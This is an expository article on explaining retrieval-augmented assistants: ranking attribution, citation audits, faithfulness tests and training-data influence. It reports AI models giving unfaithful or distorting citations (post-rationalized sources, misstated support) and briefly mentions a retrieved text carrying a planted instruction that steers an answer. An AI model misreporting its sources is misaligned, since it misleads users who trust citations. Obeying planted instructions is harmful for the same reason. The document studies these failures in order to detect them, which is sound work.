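Many assistants compare meanings instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns the question and each passage into vectors, or embeddings, and the score is the similarity between the two vectors. This can match "headphones" to "audio products", which BM25 can't, but the score no longer splits into one number per word.

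Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, attribute this to the multiplication of the two vectors. "Headphones" raises the score only in combination with something in the passage, such as "audio", so the effect must be attributed to the pair. The encoder also processes each text as a whole. Deleting "opened" changes how it represents the remaining words, whereas in BM25 their contributions would stay the same.

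An alternative is to score pairs of words, one from each text. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) does this by extending integrated gradients, which moves step by step from an uninformative reference input to the real one and adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. The extended method produces a table with a row for each token of one text and a column for each token of the other. In an example from Opitz and colleagues, the entries add up to within 0.001 of the similarity score, 0.618. That accuracy requires fine-tuning the encoder first, so only an approximate version is available for a search system already in use.

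Möller and colleagues found that a few token pairs can dominate a score, and that encoders focus on nouns and verbs. But the encoders needed most of the tokens to predict accurately, so a short list of top pairs may leave out much of what they used.

ColBERT, another retrieval model, is easier to explain. It keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match in the passage for each query token, and adds up the scores of those matches. The total splits exactly by query token, as with BM25. But Opitz and colleagues warn that each token's vector also contains information from the words around it, so the match between "headphones" and "audio" may depend partly on "opened".

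One can still assign scores to single words by choosing a baseline, but the scores depend on that choice. In *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019) explained three early neural rankers with a version of SHAP that compares a document with a reference document. They tried five kinds of reference, including unknown words, words common across documents, and random documents. In most cases, the explanations from two different references shared fewer than half of their words. For the query "cult lifestyles" and an article about clashes at a Nigerian university, the important words included "style" and "followers" with one reference, and "college" and "university" with another.

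### LIME and SHAP for a ranked list

*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) turns a search ranking into the single number that SHAP needs. It removes the same feature from every document, ranks the documents again and measures how similar the new order is to the old one. The measure can cover the whole list, only the top k, or the position of one document. Passage B's position is the natural choice for someone asking why that passage was missing.

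Explaining each document's score separately can be misleading about what determined the order. Heuss and colleagues show this with an artificial model that ranks job applicants and cuts an applicant's score to a tenth if they don't meet the minimum requirements. In one search, all the applicants met the requirements, so the requirements didn't affect the order. Ordinary SHAP still gave them a high attribution, because meeting them raised every applicant's score. RankingSHAP correctly gave them an attribution near 0. The same problem would arise with "return" in a BM25 search if every passage contained the word once.

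In *RankSHAP*, Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024) instead use a standard measure of ranking quality that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. To test the word scores, they kept the seven most important words, added up the scores of those that appear in each document, and checked how well these sums reproduced the original order. The table gives Kendall's tau on the MS MARCO collection, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

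| Ranker | 10 documents | 20 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| T5 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

A tau of 0.63 means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.36 means 68%. Other methods did worse. For BM25 with ten documents, RankingSHAP reached 0.52 and RankLIME, an adaptation of LIME, reached 0.45.

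The BM25 row is a useful check because each word's exact contribution to a passage's score is known, and these contributions would reproduce the order perfectly. RankSHAP reproduces it only partly, probably because it gives each word one score for the whole list and so can't account for a word that occurs once in one passage and twice in another. There is no reason to use an approximation like this on a BM25 search.

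Chowdhury and colleagues also showed 30 people sets of five passages with word scores and asked them to guess the order that a BERT ranker had chosen. The rank correlation (tau) between their guesses and the ranker's order was 0.56 when the scores came from RankSHAP and 0.23 when they were random. The explanations seem to help, although people could partly guess the order from the passages alone.

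### Retrieval rank and influence on the answer

Even a perfect explanation of the ranking doesn't show which passage the model relied on. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. They gave three language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters ten passages per question and estimated each passage's contribution to the answer as a Shapley value.

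Depending on the models and dataset, the search's top passage was not among the three that most influenced the answer in 16.0% to 77.5% of questions. In 15.0% to 83.0%, the search had ranked the most influential passage outside its top three. If the two rankings were unrelated, both figures would be about 70%, so in the worst combinations the search's ranking was no better than chance at predicting which passages the model used.

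The worst results came from PopQA, a set of questions about facts on Wikipedia. The models may have been able to answer some of the questions without the passages, which can lower the passages' scores. The passages were also short, averaging 50 to 90 words. Still, an assistant that shows its top search result as the reason for its answer would often be giving the wrong reason.

Randl and colleagues also examined which words mattered most to the two embedding-based retrievers. Nouns and names made up about half of the most important words for one and over 70% for the other. They conclude that both retrievers rely heavily on keyword overlap, but the evidence is much stronger for DRAGON than for Arctic Embed 2. The more important half of the document's tokens included 99% of the query's words for DRAGON and 30% for Arctic Embed 2.

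### Passages that missed the cut-off

Attribution on the final prompt works well when the prompt contains the text that caused the mistake. Wang and colleagues cite an incident in which Google's AI Overviews suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke from Reddit was among the retrieved texts. Removing the joke and rerunning the model would have shown that the joke was the cause. The method fails when the model made the mistake because the search left out a passage.

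Suppose the invented shop's search keeps only the top two passages, and the customer writes "unboxed" instead of "opened". BM25 finds no match for "unboxed", so passage B's score falls from 1.45 to 0.47, below passage C's 0.65. The model receives A and C and answers that the headphones can be returned. Attribution on this prompt would attribute the "yes" to passage A and couldn't score B, which isn't in the prompt.

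The engineer can test this by adding the missing passage to the prompt and rerunning the model. Good candidates are the passages ranked just below the cut-off and any that someone familiar with the policy would expect to see.

The cut-off also makes a word's effect abrupt. Passage B drops out as soon as its score falls below 0.65, and any smaller decrease changes nothing. A linear surrogate, such as the one LIME fits, describes such an abrupt change poorly.

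A score for a word in the question also mixes two effects, because the word influences both which passages the search finds and how the model reads them. Holding the passages fixed separates the two. Here are invented probabilities of "no" for both wordings with both sets of passages:

| Wording of the question | With passages A and B | With passages A and C |
|---|---|---|
| "opened" | 0.90 | 0.10 |
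| "unboxed" | 0.85 | 0.10 |

In normal use, changing "opened" to "unboxed" moves the assistant from the top left cell to the bottom right, and the probability of "no" falls by 0.80. With passages A and B held fixed, the new wording lowers it by only 0.05, so the model handles "unboxed" almost as well as "opened". The change of passages accounts for the other 0.75. If the passages are changed first, retrieval accounts for the full 0.80 and wording for none of it. Because the split depends on the order, it is better to report all four cells. Both orders attribute most of the drop to retrieval, so the search needs fixing rather than the model.

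A change in wording can also affect the answer solely through how the model reads the question. If the customer writes "I haven't opened my headphones", BM25 still matches "opened" and finds the same two passages, but the answer should change to "yes".

Checking the effect on retrieval takes little compute because only the search has to be rerun. Checking the effect on generation requires rerunning the model with the passages held fixed. ContextCite measures neither effect because it scores only the passages.

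### Duplicate passages

A search often finds the same information twice. Shops repeat their policies on several pages, and the software that splits documents into passages often lets neighboring passages overlap so that sentences keep their context.

In a variant of the invented example, passage A stays in place and the assistant receives two copies of passage B. The probability of "no" is 0.1 with neither copy and 0.9 with one or both, so the copies behave like the two units in the "or" rule for refunds. Each copy has a leave-one-out score of 0, because the other copy keeps the probability at 0.9. Each has a Shapley value of 0.4, half of their joint effect of 0.8.

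A passage's Shapley value depends on how many copies of it there are. With four copies, each would get 0.2, and a less influential passage that appears only once could rank above all of them.

The texts don't have to be identical. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One retrieved text states the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Either text alone is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out could miss the attack.

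*MaxShapley* (2025) handles overlapping sources by changing what they get credit for. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each point, a set of sources is scored by the rating of its best source. If both copies of passage B fully support the only key point, each gets 0.5, and extra copies don't raise the total. Because the ratings measure support, B would get the same credit even if the model that wrote the answer hadn't used it, which makes the method a form of corroborative attribution.

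The simplest way to find what caused the answer is to group passages with the same content and remove them together. In the example, the group of two copies has a leave-one-out score of 0.8.

### Rules for which passages are enough

Rorseth and colleagues look for rules about which passages always lead to a certain kind of answer, rather than assigning scores. Let S be the set of all retrieved passages, and R a smaller set within it. The user first chooses a property to test for, such as "the assistant refuses the return".

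- R gives a retention rule if the answer has the property for every selection of passages from S that includes all of R.
- R gives an omission rule if the answer has the property for every selection from S that includes none of R.

When passage B has two copies and we count the more likely reply as the answer, two short retention rules hold. The assistant refuses whenever the first copy is present, and it refuses whenever the second copy is present. The omission rule is that the assistant allows the return whenever both are missing. These rules describe the situation exactly, whereas the scores of 0 and 0.4 each describe only part of it.

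Finding all the rules could require running the model on every combination of passages. The search avoids some of these runs by starting with the full set and moving to smaller ones. Suppose the answer lacks the property when the model receives passages 1, 2 and 3. No smaller subset of the three can then give a retention rule, because the rule would have to hold whenever that subset is present, including when the model receives all three. The search can therefore skip those subsets.

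Rorseth and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 Mini on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question is meant to require two sources. Ten sources have 1,024 possible combinations. Finding the omission rules took about 250 runs, the retention rules about 500, and both together about 750. They estimate this takes a few minutes when the model answers in under a second. The number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of sources, and they consider ten sources the practical limit.

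For larger sets, they suggest treating groups of documents as single sources, discarding groups that don't appear in any short rule, and splitting the rest. They calculate that this takes at most 78 runs in an imagined case with 50 documents, two of which together cause the problem. It would save far fewer runs if many documents mattered.

A second experiment compared the rules with the dataset's labels, using five sources per question and three models: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Retention rules were about correct answers, and omission rules were about incorrect ones. The labels predicted nearly all the omission rules that the search found, but the search missed many other omission rules that the labels predicted. For retention rules, the search found nearly all the predicted rules, along with many that the labels did not predict.

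Both gaps have the same causes. The models often guessed correctly from stored knowledge, although their instructions were to reply "N/A" if the sources didn't contain the answer. Some supposedly irrelevant sources were also useful. For a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, a source that mentioned an early Beastie Boys song could replace the one that gave the year the Beastie Boys formed.

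The unexpected rules are therefore not necessarily bad explanations. If a model answers correctly with only one of the two labeled sources, a rule that it needs only one is true of the model, even if it contradicts the dataset. The labels show what a careful reader would need, which may differ from what the model needs.

Taking the majority of up to ten replies for each combination hardly changed the results, so randomness was a minor problem. But "always" covers only combinations of the retrieved passages, so no rule can include passage B if it missed the cut-off.

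### What the retrieval log should contain

For the question with "unboxed", a sufficient log for the invented shop might look like this:

| Step | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Index version 12; three passages, each with its source page, position and version |
| Rewriting | The customer's original message; search query "unboxed headphones 20 days ago return" |
| Scoring | BM25 with its settings; A 1.12 (return 0.65, days 0.47), C 0.65 (days), B 0.47 (return) |
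| Cut-off | k = 2; A and C kept, B left out |
| Reranking | None |
| Answer | Full prompt, model version and settings, reply |

An engineer can find the fault from this without running anything. "Unboxed" matched no passage, and B ranked third in a search that kept only the top two. A log of only the passages sent to the model would not include B, so the search should also record some results from below the cut-off. In a large collection, the next 20 or so would probably include most near misses. The engineer can score any other passage later if the old index still exists.

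When retrieval uses embeddings, the scoring entry can't break the score down by word. It should instead name the exact encoder version, because a different version would produce different similarities. If a reranker removes passages, its entry needs the scores of both the passages it removed and those it kept.

The log should also make it possible to rerun the model with the retrieved passages held fixed. This requires the text of each passage as it was when the model received it, and the order of the passages.

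## What source citations show

Customers don't see the retrieval log, but many assistants show them citations, which are markers or links connecting a sentence to a source. The invented shop's assistant might answer, "No, we can't take back opened audio products [B]." A customer could take the marker to mean that passage B supports the sentence (corroborative attribution) or that the assistant got the sentence from passage B (contributive attribution). Whether the marker can have the second meaning depends partly on how the service attaches citations.

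### How a citation gets attached

The model often writes the citation marker along with the answer. OpenAI's documentation says that web search includes inline citations by default and records each source's address, title and position in the answer. xAI's search tool can also put numbered links in the text. If a developer turns them off, the tool may still list the sources it encountered while searching, but this list is more like a partial retrieval log than a set of citations because it doesn't connect the sources to any sentence.

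A model can also finish the answer before adding citations. Cohere's *RAG Citations* describes a "fast" mode, in which the model writes citations as it goes, and a default "accurate" mode, in which it completes the response and then assigns sources to particular parts of it. The accurate mode places citations more precisely.

In another method, the model cites a span of text and software copies the quotation. Anthropic's *Citations* gives the example of a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Software splits the document into sentences. The model answers that the grass is green and adds a citation in a fixed format, which software converts into a pointer to characters 0 to 20 and the sentence found there. The May 2026 version of *Citations* guaranteed that these pointers are valid. A valid pointer rules out an invented quotation, but the quoted sentence may not support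 the claim.

Citations are most doubtful when a separate search selects them after the model has answered. Wallat and colleagues describe two versions of this method. In the first, the model answers without any documents, and a search then looks for evidence. The cited page can't have influenced the answer, because the model never received it. In the second, the model reads retrieved documents, but an independent search selects what to cite. The model may have used the cited page, but the citation isn't evidence that it did. Wallat and colleagues call both versions unfaithful to the model by design.

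| How the citation gets attached | Example | Can it reflect use of the source? |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a marker with the answer | OpenAI, xAI, Cohere's fast mode | Yes, but nothing guarantees it |
| The model finishes the answer, then adds citations | Cohere's accurate mode | Yes, but nothing guarantees it |
| The model points to a span and software copies the text | Anthropic | Yes, but nothing guarantees it |
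| A separate search runs after the answer | Answering first, then searching | No |

Cohere's two modes differ less than they seem to, because an inline marker usually follows the words it covers. In both modes, then, the model has already written the claim when it picks the source.

Google's search tool returns data that link parts of the answer to web pages. Such data look the same whether the model chose the link or software matched it later, so an outsider can't tell from the output which method was used.

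Developers sometimes describe citations as if they recorded which sources the model used. OpenAI's documentation refers to the places in the answer "where those sources were used", and Cohere's documentation describes fast citations as appearing at the moment the model uses a source. When Anthropic (2025) announced its feature, it described the cited passages as those that Claude "uses to generate responses", although its current documentation refers more cautiously to passages that support each claim. Saying that a model used a source is a causal claim, and the format of a citation can't establish it.

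Citations don't show everything the assistant read. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages an assistant apparently visited from those it cited. Some answers involve no search. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only 50.3% of 380 requests. The answers it gave without searching had no citations but still averaged more than 1,300 characters.

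### Measuring whether sources support the answer

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a correct citation. Suppose the invented assistant gives a longer reply:

| Statement | Passage cited | Passage that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "We can't take back opened audio products." | B | B |
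| "You can return other products within 30 days." | C | A |
| "Delivery takes three days." | None | C |

One of the two citations is correct, so precision is 1/2. One of the three statements has a correct citation, so recall is 1/3.

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, call precision "citation accuracy" and use a stricter form of recall called "citation thoroughness":

thoroughness = correct citations / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

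Thoroughness is also 1/3 in the shop example. If the assistant had also listed a second page that repeats passage B's rule, thoroughness would fall to 1/4, although the customer would gain nothing from a citation to that page. Recall would stay at 1/3.

None of these measures accounts for how important each statement is. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had five citations attached to the word "novel" and the book's title, which was already in the question, and none to "three months". An answer like this can have high precision even though the one fact the user asked for has no citation.

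### Audits of commercial assistants

In an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (cited in *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). This figure measures recall, so sentences without any citation lower it. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50–90% of responses from seven models lacked full support from their sources (summarized in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, 2026). For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

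In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public search and research tools. Of these questions, 168 were on debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. GPT-5 then judged which sources supported which statements. Citation accuracy was 40–68% for the ordinary search tools from You.com, Bing and Perplexity. These are the results for "deep research" tools, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and for GPT-5's ordinary web search:

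| System | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

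GPT-5 products have both the highest and the lowest accuracy, so how a product searches and cites can matter as much as the model's name. One measure is not enough to judge a product. You.com's thoroughness is high because it cited most of the support that existed, but three quarters of its relevant statements had no support to cite.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On 100 judgments that people also made, GPT-5's verdicts correlated with theirs at only 0.62, and GPT-5 was judging its own products along with the others. The paper also gives Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

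Seo and colleagues used a much larger sample. They sent 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from five companies, downloaded the cited pages where they could, and had GPT-4o mini compare 761,495 citing sentences with their sources. They found that 30.6% of citations distorted the source, for example by dropping an important qualification or stating something the page didn't contain. Across models, the rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9%.

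The researchers also checked whether the type of source suited the question, since a personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. Models that did well on suitability often did badly on accuracy, and vice versa. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but distorted the source in 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku rarely distorted its sources, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable.

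Even a low error rate per citation affects many answers when each answer has many citations. Claude Sonnet distorted 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distortion.

This audit's main weakness is that it could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, with most failures on forums. Seo and colleagues argue that their error rates are therefore lower bounds. This is plausible for unsuitable sources, since forums often count as unsuitable, but less clear for distortion. Most citations were either fully supported or completely unsupported. Incomplete downloads would produce the same pattern, because the judge can't find a claim in missing text. The judge's ratings agreed well with people's on 200 samples for each type of rating.

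An audit of a model may not apply to the product people use. In *Sources of Truth*, GPT-5.4 mini cited 21 different websites in English when called directly, while ChatGPT cited 641. For Google and Perplexity, the gap between model and product was much smaller.

Assistants that cite sources more often are also not necessarily right more often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers and was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time. Across six models, the correlation between citation frequency and accuracy was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, but the comparison doesn't support using citation frequency as a sign of quality.

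### Citations and readers' trust

Readers seem to find an answer more credible when it has more citations, whether or not the sources support it. Seo and colleagues cite studies by Ding and colleagues (2025) and Miroyan and colleagues (2026) as evidence for this. They also cite earlier work showing that users rarely open the cited pages.

Citation errors are hard to notice when models reach the same conclusion. All ten models in Seo and colleagues' audit agreed on one question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and 80–100% of those citations distorted the source. Readers who saw only the conclusions would have had no reason to trust one model's answer over another's.

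### Planting words to test faithfulness

Reading the cited page can show whether it supports the statement, but not whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if both are true. They derive two tests from this definition. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change the statement or reach it another way, such as from other evidence. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

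The researchers ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real user questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. They then took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase alone is no evidence for the claim, so they took a citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization, in which the model arrives at an answer before finding a source that matches it.

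| Passage that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the first answer didn't cite | 57% |
| Passage that the first answer cited for something else | 55% |

The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited in a test designed to elicit such citations. The paper's abstract describes it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness, but it isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The 12% is 116 out of 936 cases, although the researchers had prepared 1,344. It apparently counts only the runs in which the model repeated its original statement.

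### A reproduction with a control

The first test also had no control run to show how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added a control run in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to another passage.

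In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

They measured the effect of planting as a difference:

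effect = P(cites the passage with the words) − P(cites the passage without the words)

For a relevant passage that the first answer didn't cite, we know the second term is 0 without running a new experiment. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. Khan and Bhuyan always had the model choose its most likely next token, so the same input gives the same answer, which didn't cite the passage for the statement in question.

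For random passages, the control has to be measured because the researchers also replaced one of the original passages with one from another question. Without planted words, the models cited this replacement in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control matters most for passages that the first answer already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages for that reason, so the citation rate before planting was 100%. After planting, the model cited them somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time. This high rate reflects the selection, and the measured effect of planting is negative. A fairer count includes only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words.

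| Dataset | Relevant but uncited passage | Random passage | Cited for another sentence: raw rate, anywhere in the answer | Cited for another sentence: effect on the same statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 84.1% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 78.9% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 82.0% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 89.6% | 10.6% |

All columns except the raw rate show the effect after subtracting the control. In the last column, only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

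Wallat and colleagues say they checked for citations of the specific statement, so their 55% may not have this problem. Their figures are still much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's, and the two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause of the gap. Command R+ is larger and was specially trained to cite sources. It first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, and it attaches citations to short phrases rather than whole sentences.

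Khan and Bhuyan also scored differently, keeping every case, including those where the model didn't repeat the planted words. The model used those words in 60–74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their appearance is weak evidence that the planting had an effect. Keeping only answers that contain the words would raise the 14.0% on Natural Questions to at most about 23%, assuming the words appeared equally often after planting. That is still far below 57%, so filtering alone can't explain the difference.

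The rates also vary between datasets for the same model. They are lower on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of these differences lowers them. A rate from one dataset is therefore not a general property of a model.

### What a moved citation proves

Suppose an engineer at the invented shop adds "opened audio products" to passage C, which is about delivery times, and the citation moves from B to C. This shows that the assistant's citations depend at least partly on matching words, but not that the original "no" came from stored knowledge.

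In the earlier invented example, removing passage B lowered the probability of "no" from 0.9 to 0.1. The original answer therefore depended on B, so its citation of B was faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition. Even if the assistant used the right passage here, a few planted words might still cause it to cite the wrong one.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation of the second run. After planting, the altered passage contains words from the claim, so a model instructed to use only the numbered passages may be following that instruction when it cites the altered one. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. Their statement that the model cited a source it "did not use" is too strong for any single case, because the planted words were in the model's input and may have affected its answer.

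A citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful, because the model might have learned the answer in training and matched it to the source in a way that four extra words don't disturb. To find out whether a particular citation is faithful, an engineer has to change the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. Like any such test, this one can miss the answer's dependence on the passage if the model could also produce the answer from its training or from another passage that repeats it.

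### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the parts that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model each question twice, once with a sentence containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of similar structure. The instructions were to cite the document only if the model used it.

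They then copied internal activity from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

Each term is the strength of that preference. A score of 0 means the copied activity had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing.

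The model seems to cite only when several internal conditions hold together. Disrupting one important component could remove more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring one component typically brought back only 10–30%. One early condition is that a name in the document matches a name in the question. When the document mentions Uganda, the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question changes, and copying this representation between runs was enough to restore or break the citation.

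Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a document, as one might expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They conclude that the citation may come from a separate shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer.

The result fits the planting tests well, but the experiment can't fully separate name matching from real use of the document. The relevant sentence contained both the right name and the answer, while the unrelated one contained neither. A sentence that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a better test. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one model, mostly with one short document at a time, and didn't trace how the model produces the answer. So the two processes could share more parts than the experiment shows.

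Strengthening the components by 20% led the model to add more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with little effect on its answers. Weakening some of them removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. On questions that need several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. Changing how often the model cites doesn't necessarily make its citations faithful.

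### Training models to cite faithfully

Developers train search agents with rewards for correct final answers, which might improve their citations as a side effect. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the Qwen model they had used as a baseline. They gave every model the same five passages, so differences in searching couldn't affect the result.

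None of the agents improved detectably. The effect of planting differed from the baseline by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points across the agents and datasets. The only statistically significant change was for the worse, an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan attribute the lack of improvement to the rewards, none of which depend on whether the citation is right, so an agent that finds the correct answer but cites the wrong passage is not penalized.

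The study could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions, where the baseline rate was 14.0%, this rules out a halving of that rate but not a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth the baseline was 2.9%, so a fall of 7 points was impossible. The agents also had to answer in an unfamiliar format and without running their own searches. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the baseline. The results might differ when the agents search for themselves.

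Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty to training. Software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again, and lower the reward if the citation moved. This takes little compute because it needs no second model as a judge. However, a model might learn only to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, which is where the test always puts them.

A reward based on ablation would test use more directly. It would measure how much less likely the statement becomes when software removes the cited passage:

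reward = log P(statement | all passages) − log P(statement | all passages except the cited one)

In the invented shop example, with "no" as the statement, citing B would earn a reward of log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2, while citing C would earn 0. But this is a leave-one-out score, so a correct citation would earn little or nothing if the assistant received two copies of B or the model already knew the policy. Training might then teach the assistant to leave out citations that customers need. A developer would probably have to combine this reward with one for correctness, and remove all copies of a passage together when calculating the score.

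### Tracing an answer to training data

Even a faithful citation can only point to a document the assistant received. When an answer comes from stored knowledge, its source is in the training data. One way to look for that source is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the answer, as OLMoTrace does by finding long stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that it did, especially if many documents contain the same words.

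The alternative is to estimate influence, meaning how the answer would have differed if the model had been trained without a given document. Retraining a large model for every document would cost far too much, so most methods use an approximation:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g describes how small changes to the model's weights would affect its prediction of a text. If similar changes would make both the answer and the document more likely, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. H adjusts for the curvature of the training loss.

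In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in which the true sources are known. In October 2026 they reported results for Qwen3.5-4B models trained on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The models couldn't have learned these facts anywhere else. The benchmark scores each attribution method by recall, the share of a fact's N source documents that the method places in its top N.

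Influence methods did badly when many documents stated the same fact. As the number of such documents rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. EK-FAC was more robust, but its recall still fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly 0. BM25, the keyword-matching formula, did well throughout.

BM25 had an advantage because the invented functions have distinctive names that appear in both the question and the right documents. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 sometimes beat influence methods on earlier benchmarks and sometimes lost to them. BM25 would probably be less useful for a fact that thousands of documents state in different words.

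Much of the influence methods' trouble came from how they score a document. Usually only a few tokens contain the relevant fact, but the standard score averages over all of them. The usual training loss makes this worse, because its gradient for each token equals

(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds

where p is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact well enough to predict its key token with 99% probability, that token's signal shrinks to 1% of what the log-odds would give.

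Yu and colleagues therefore switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents included, recall for a simple influence method rose from 0.01 to 1.00. Across six methods, the average gain was 35 to 72 percentage points.

The change to log-odds also helped on an older benchmark with real facts, where the researchers retrained the model without the highest-ranked documents. Accuracy on the facts fell by 40% when they removed the documents chosen by the improved TRAK, compared with 8% for the original version. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a ranking alone, because it tests what happens without the documents.

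The benchmark covers single-token answers and facts learned in a short additional round of training, so it doesn't show how well these methods would explain a full reply from a large commercial assistant. The methods also need the training documents, and influence methods need the model's weights as well. A shop that uses a model through an online service usually doesn't have access to the documents or the weights.

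## What a conversation transcript shows

A shop with no access to a model's training data or weights still has a full log of the conversation. The customer has only a small part of this log, the on-screen transcript of what the two sides said.

### What the customer's copy leaves out

In the invented shop example, the visible transcript consists of the question about the opened headphones and the reply "No, sorry, we can't take those back." The table compares this transcript with the full log. Any one of the details in the last column could have led to the same reply.

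| Item | Visible transcript | Full log | How it could lead to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Nothing | The exact text in force that day | "If a return looks doubtful, refuse it" |
| Memory | Usually nothing | Notes from earlier chats, and any summary of older messages | A note that this was a final sale |
| Retrieved passages | Cited passages at most | Every passage the model received, in order | Passage B bans returns of opened audio products |
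| Tool calls and results | Perhaps "Checking your order" | Each request and the data that came back | The order record gives a delivery date 45 days ago |
| Reasoning | Nothing, or a summary | The full text, if the developer provides it | The model misreads "30 days" as "13 days" |
| Model version | A product name at most | The exact version | A new version applies policies more strictly |
| Sampling settings | Nothing | Temperature, length limit, any random seed | A high temperature makes an unlikely "no" more common |
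| Filters | Only the final text | The model's draft and what the filter did to it | A filter replaces a "yes" with a standard refusal |

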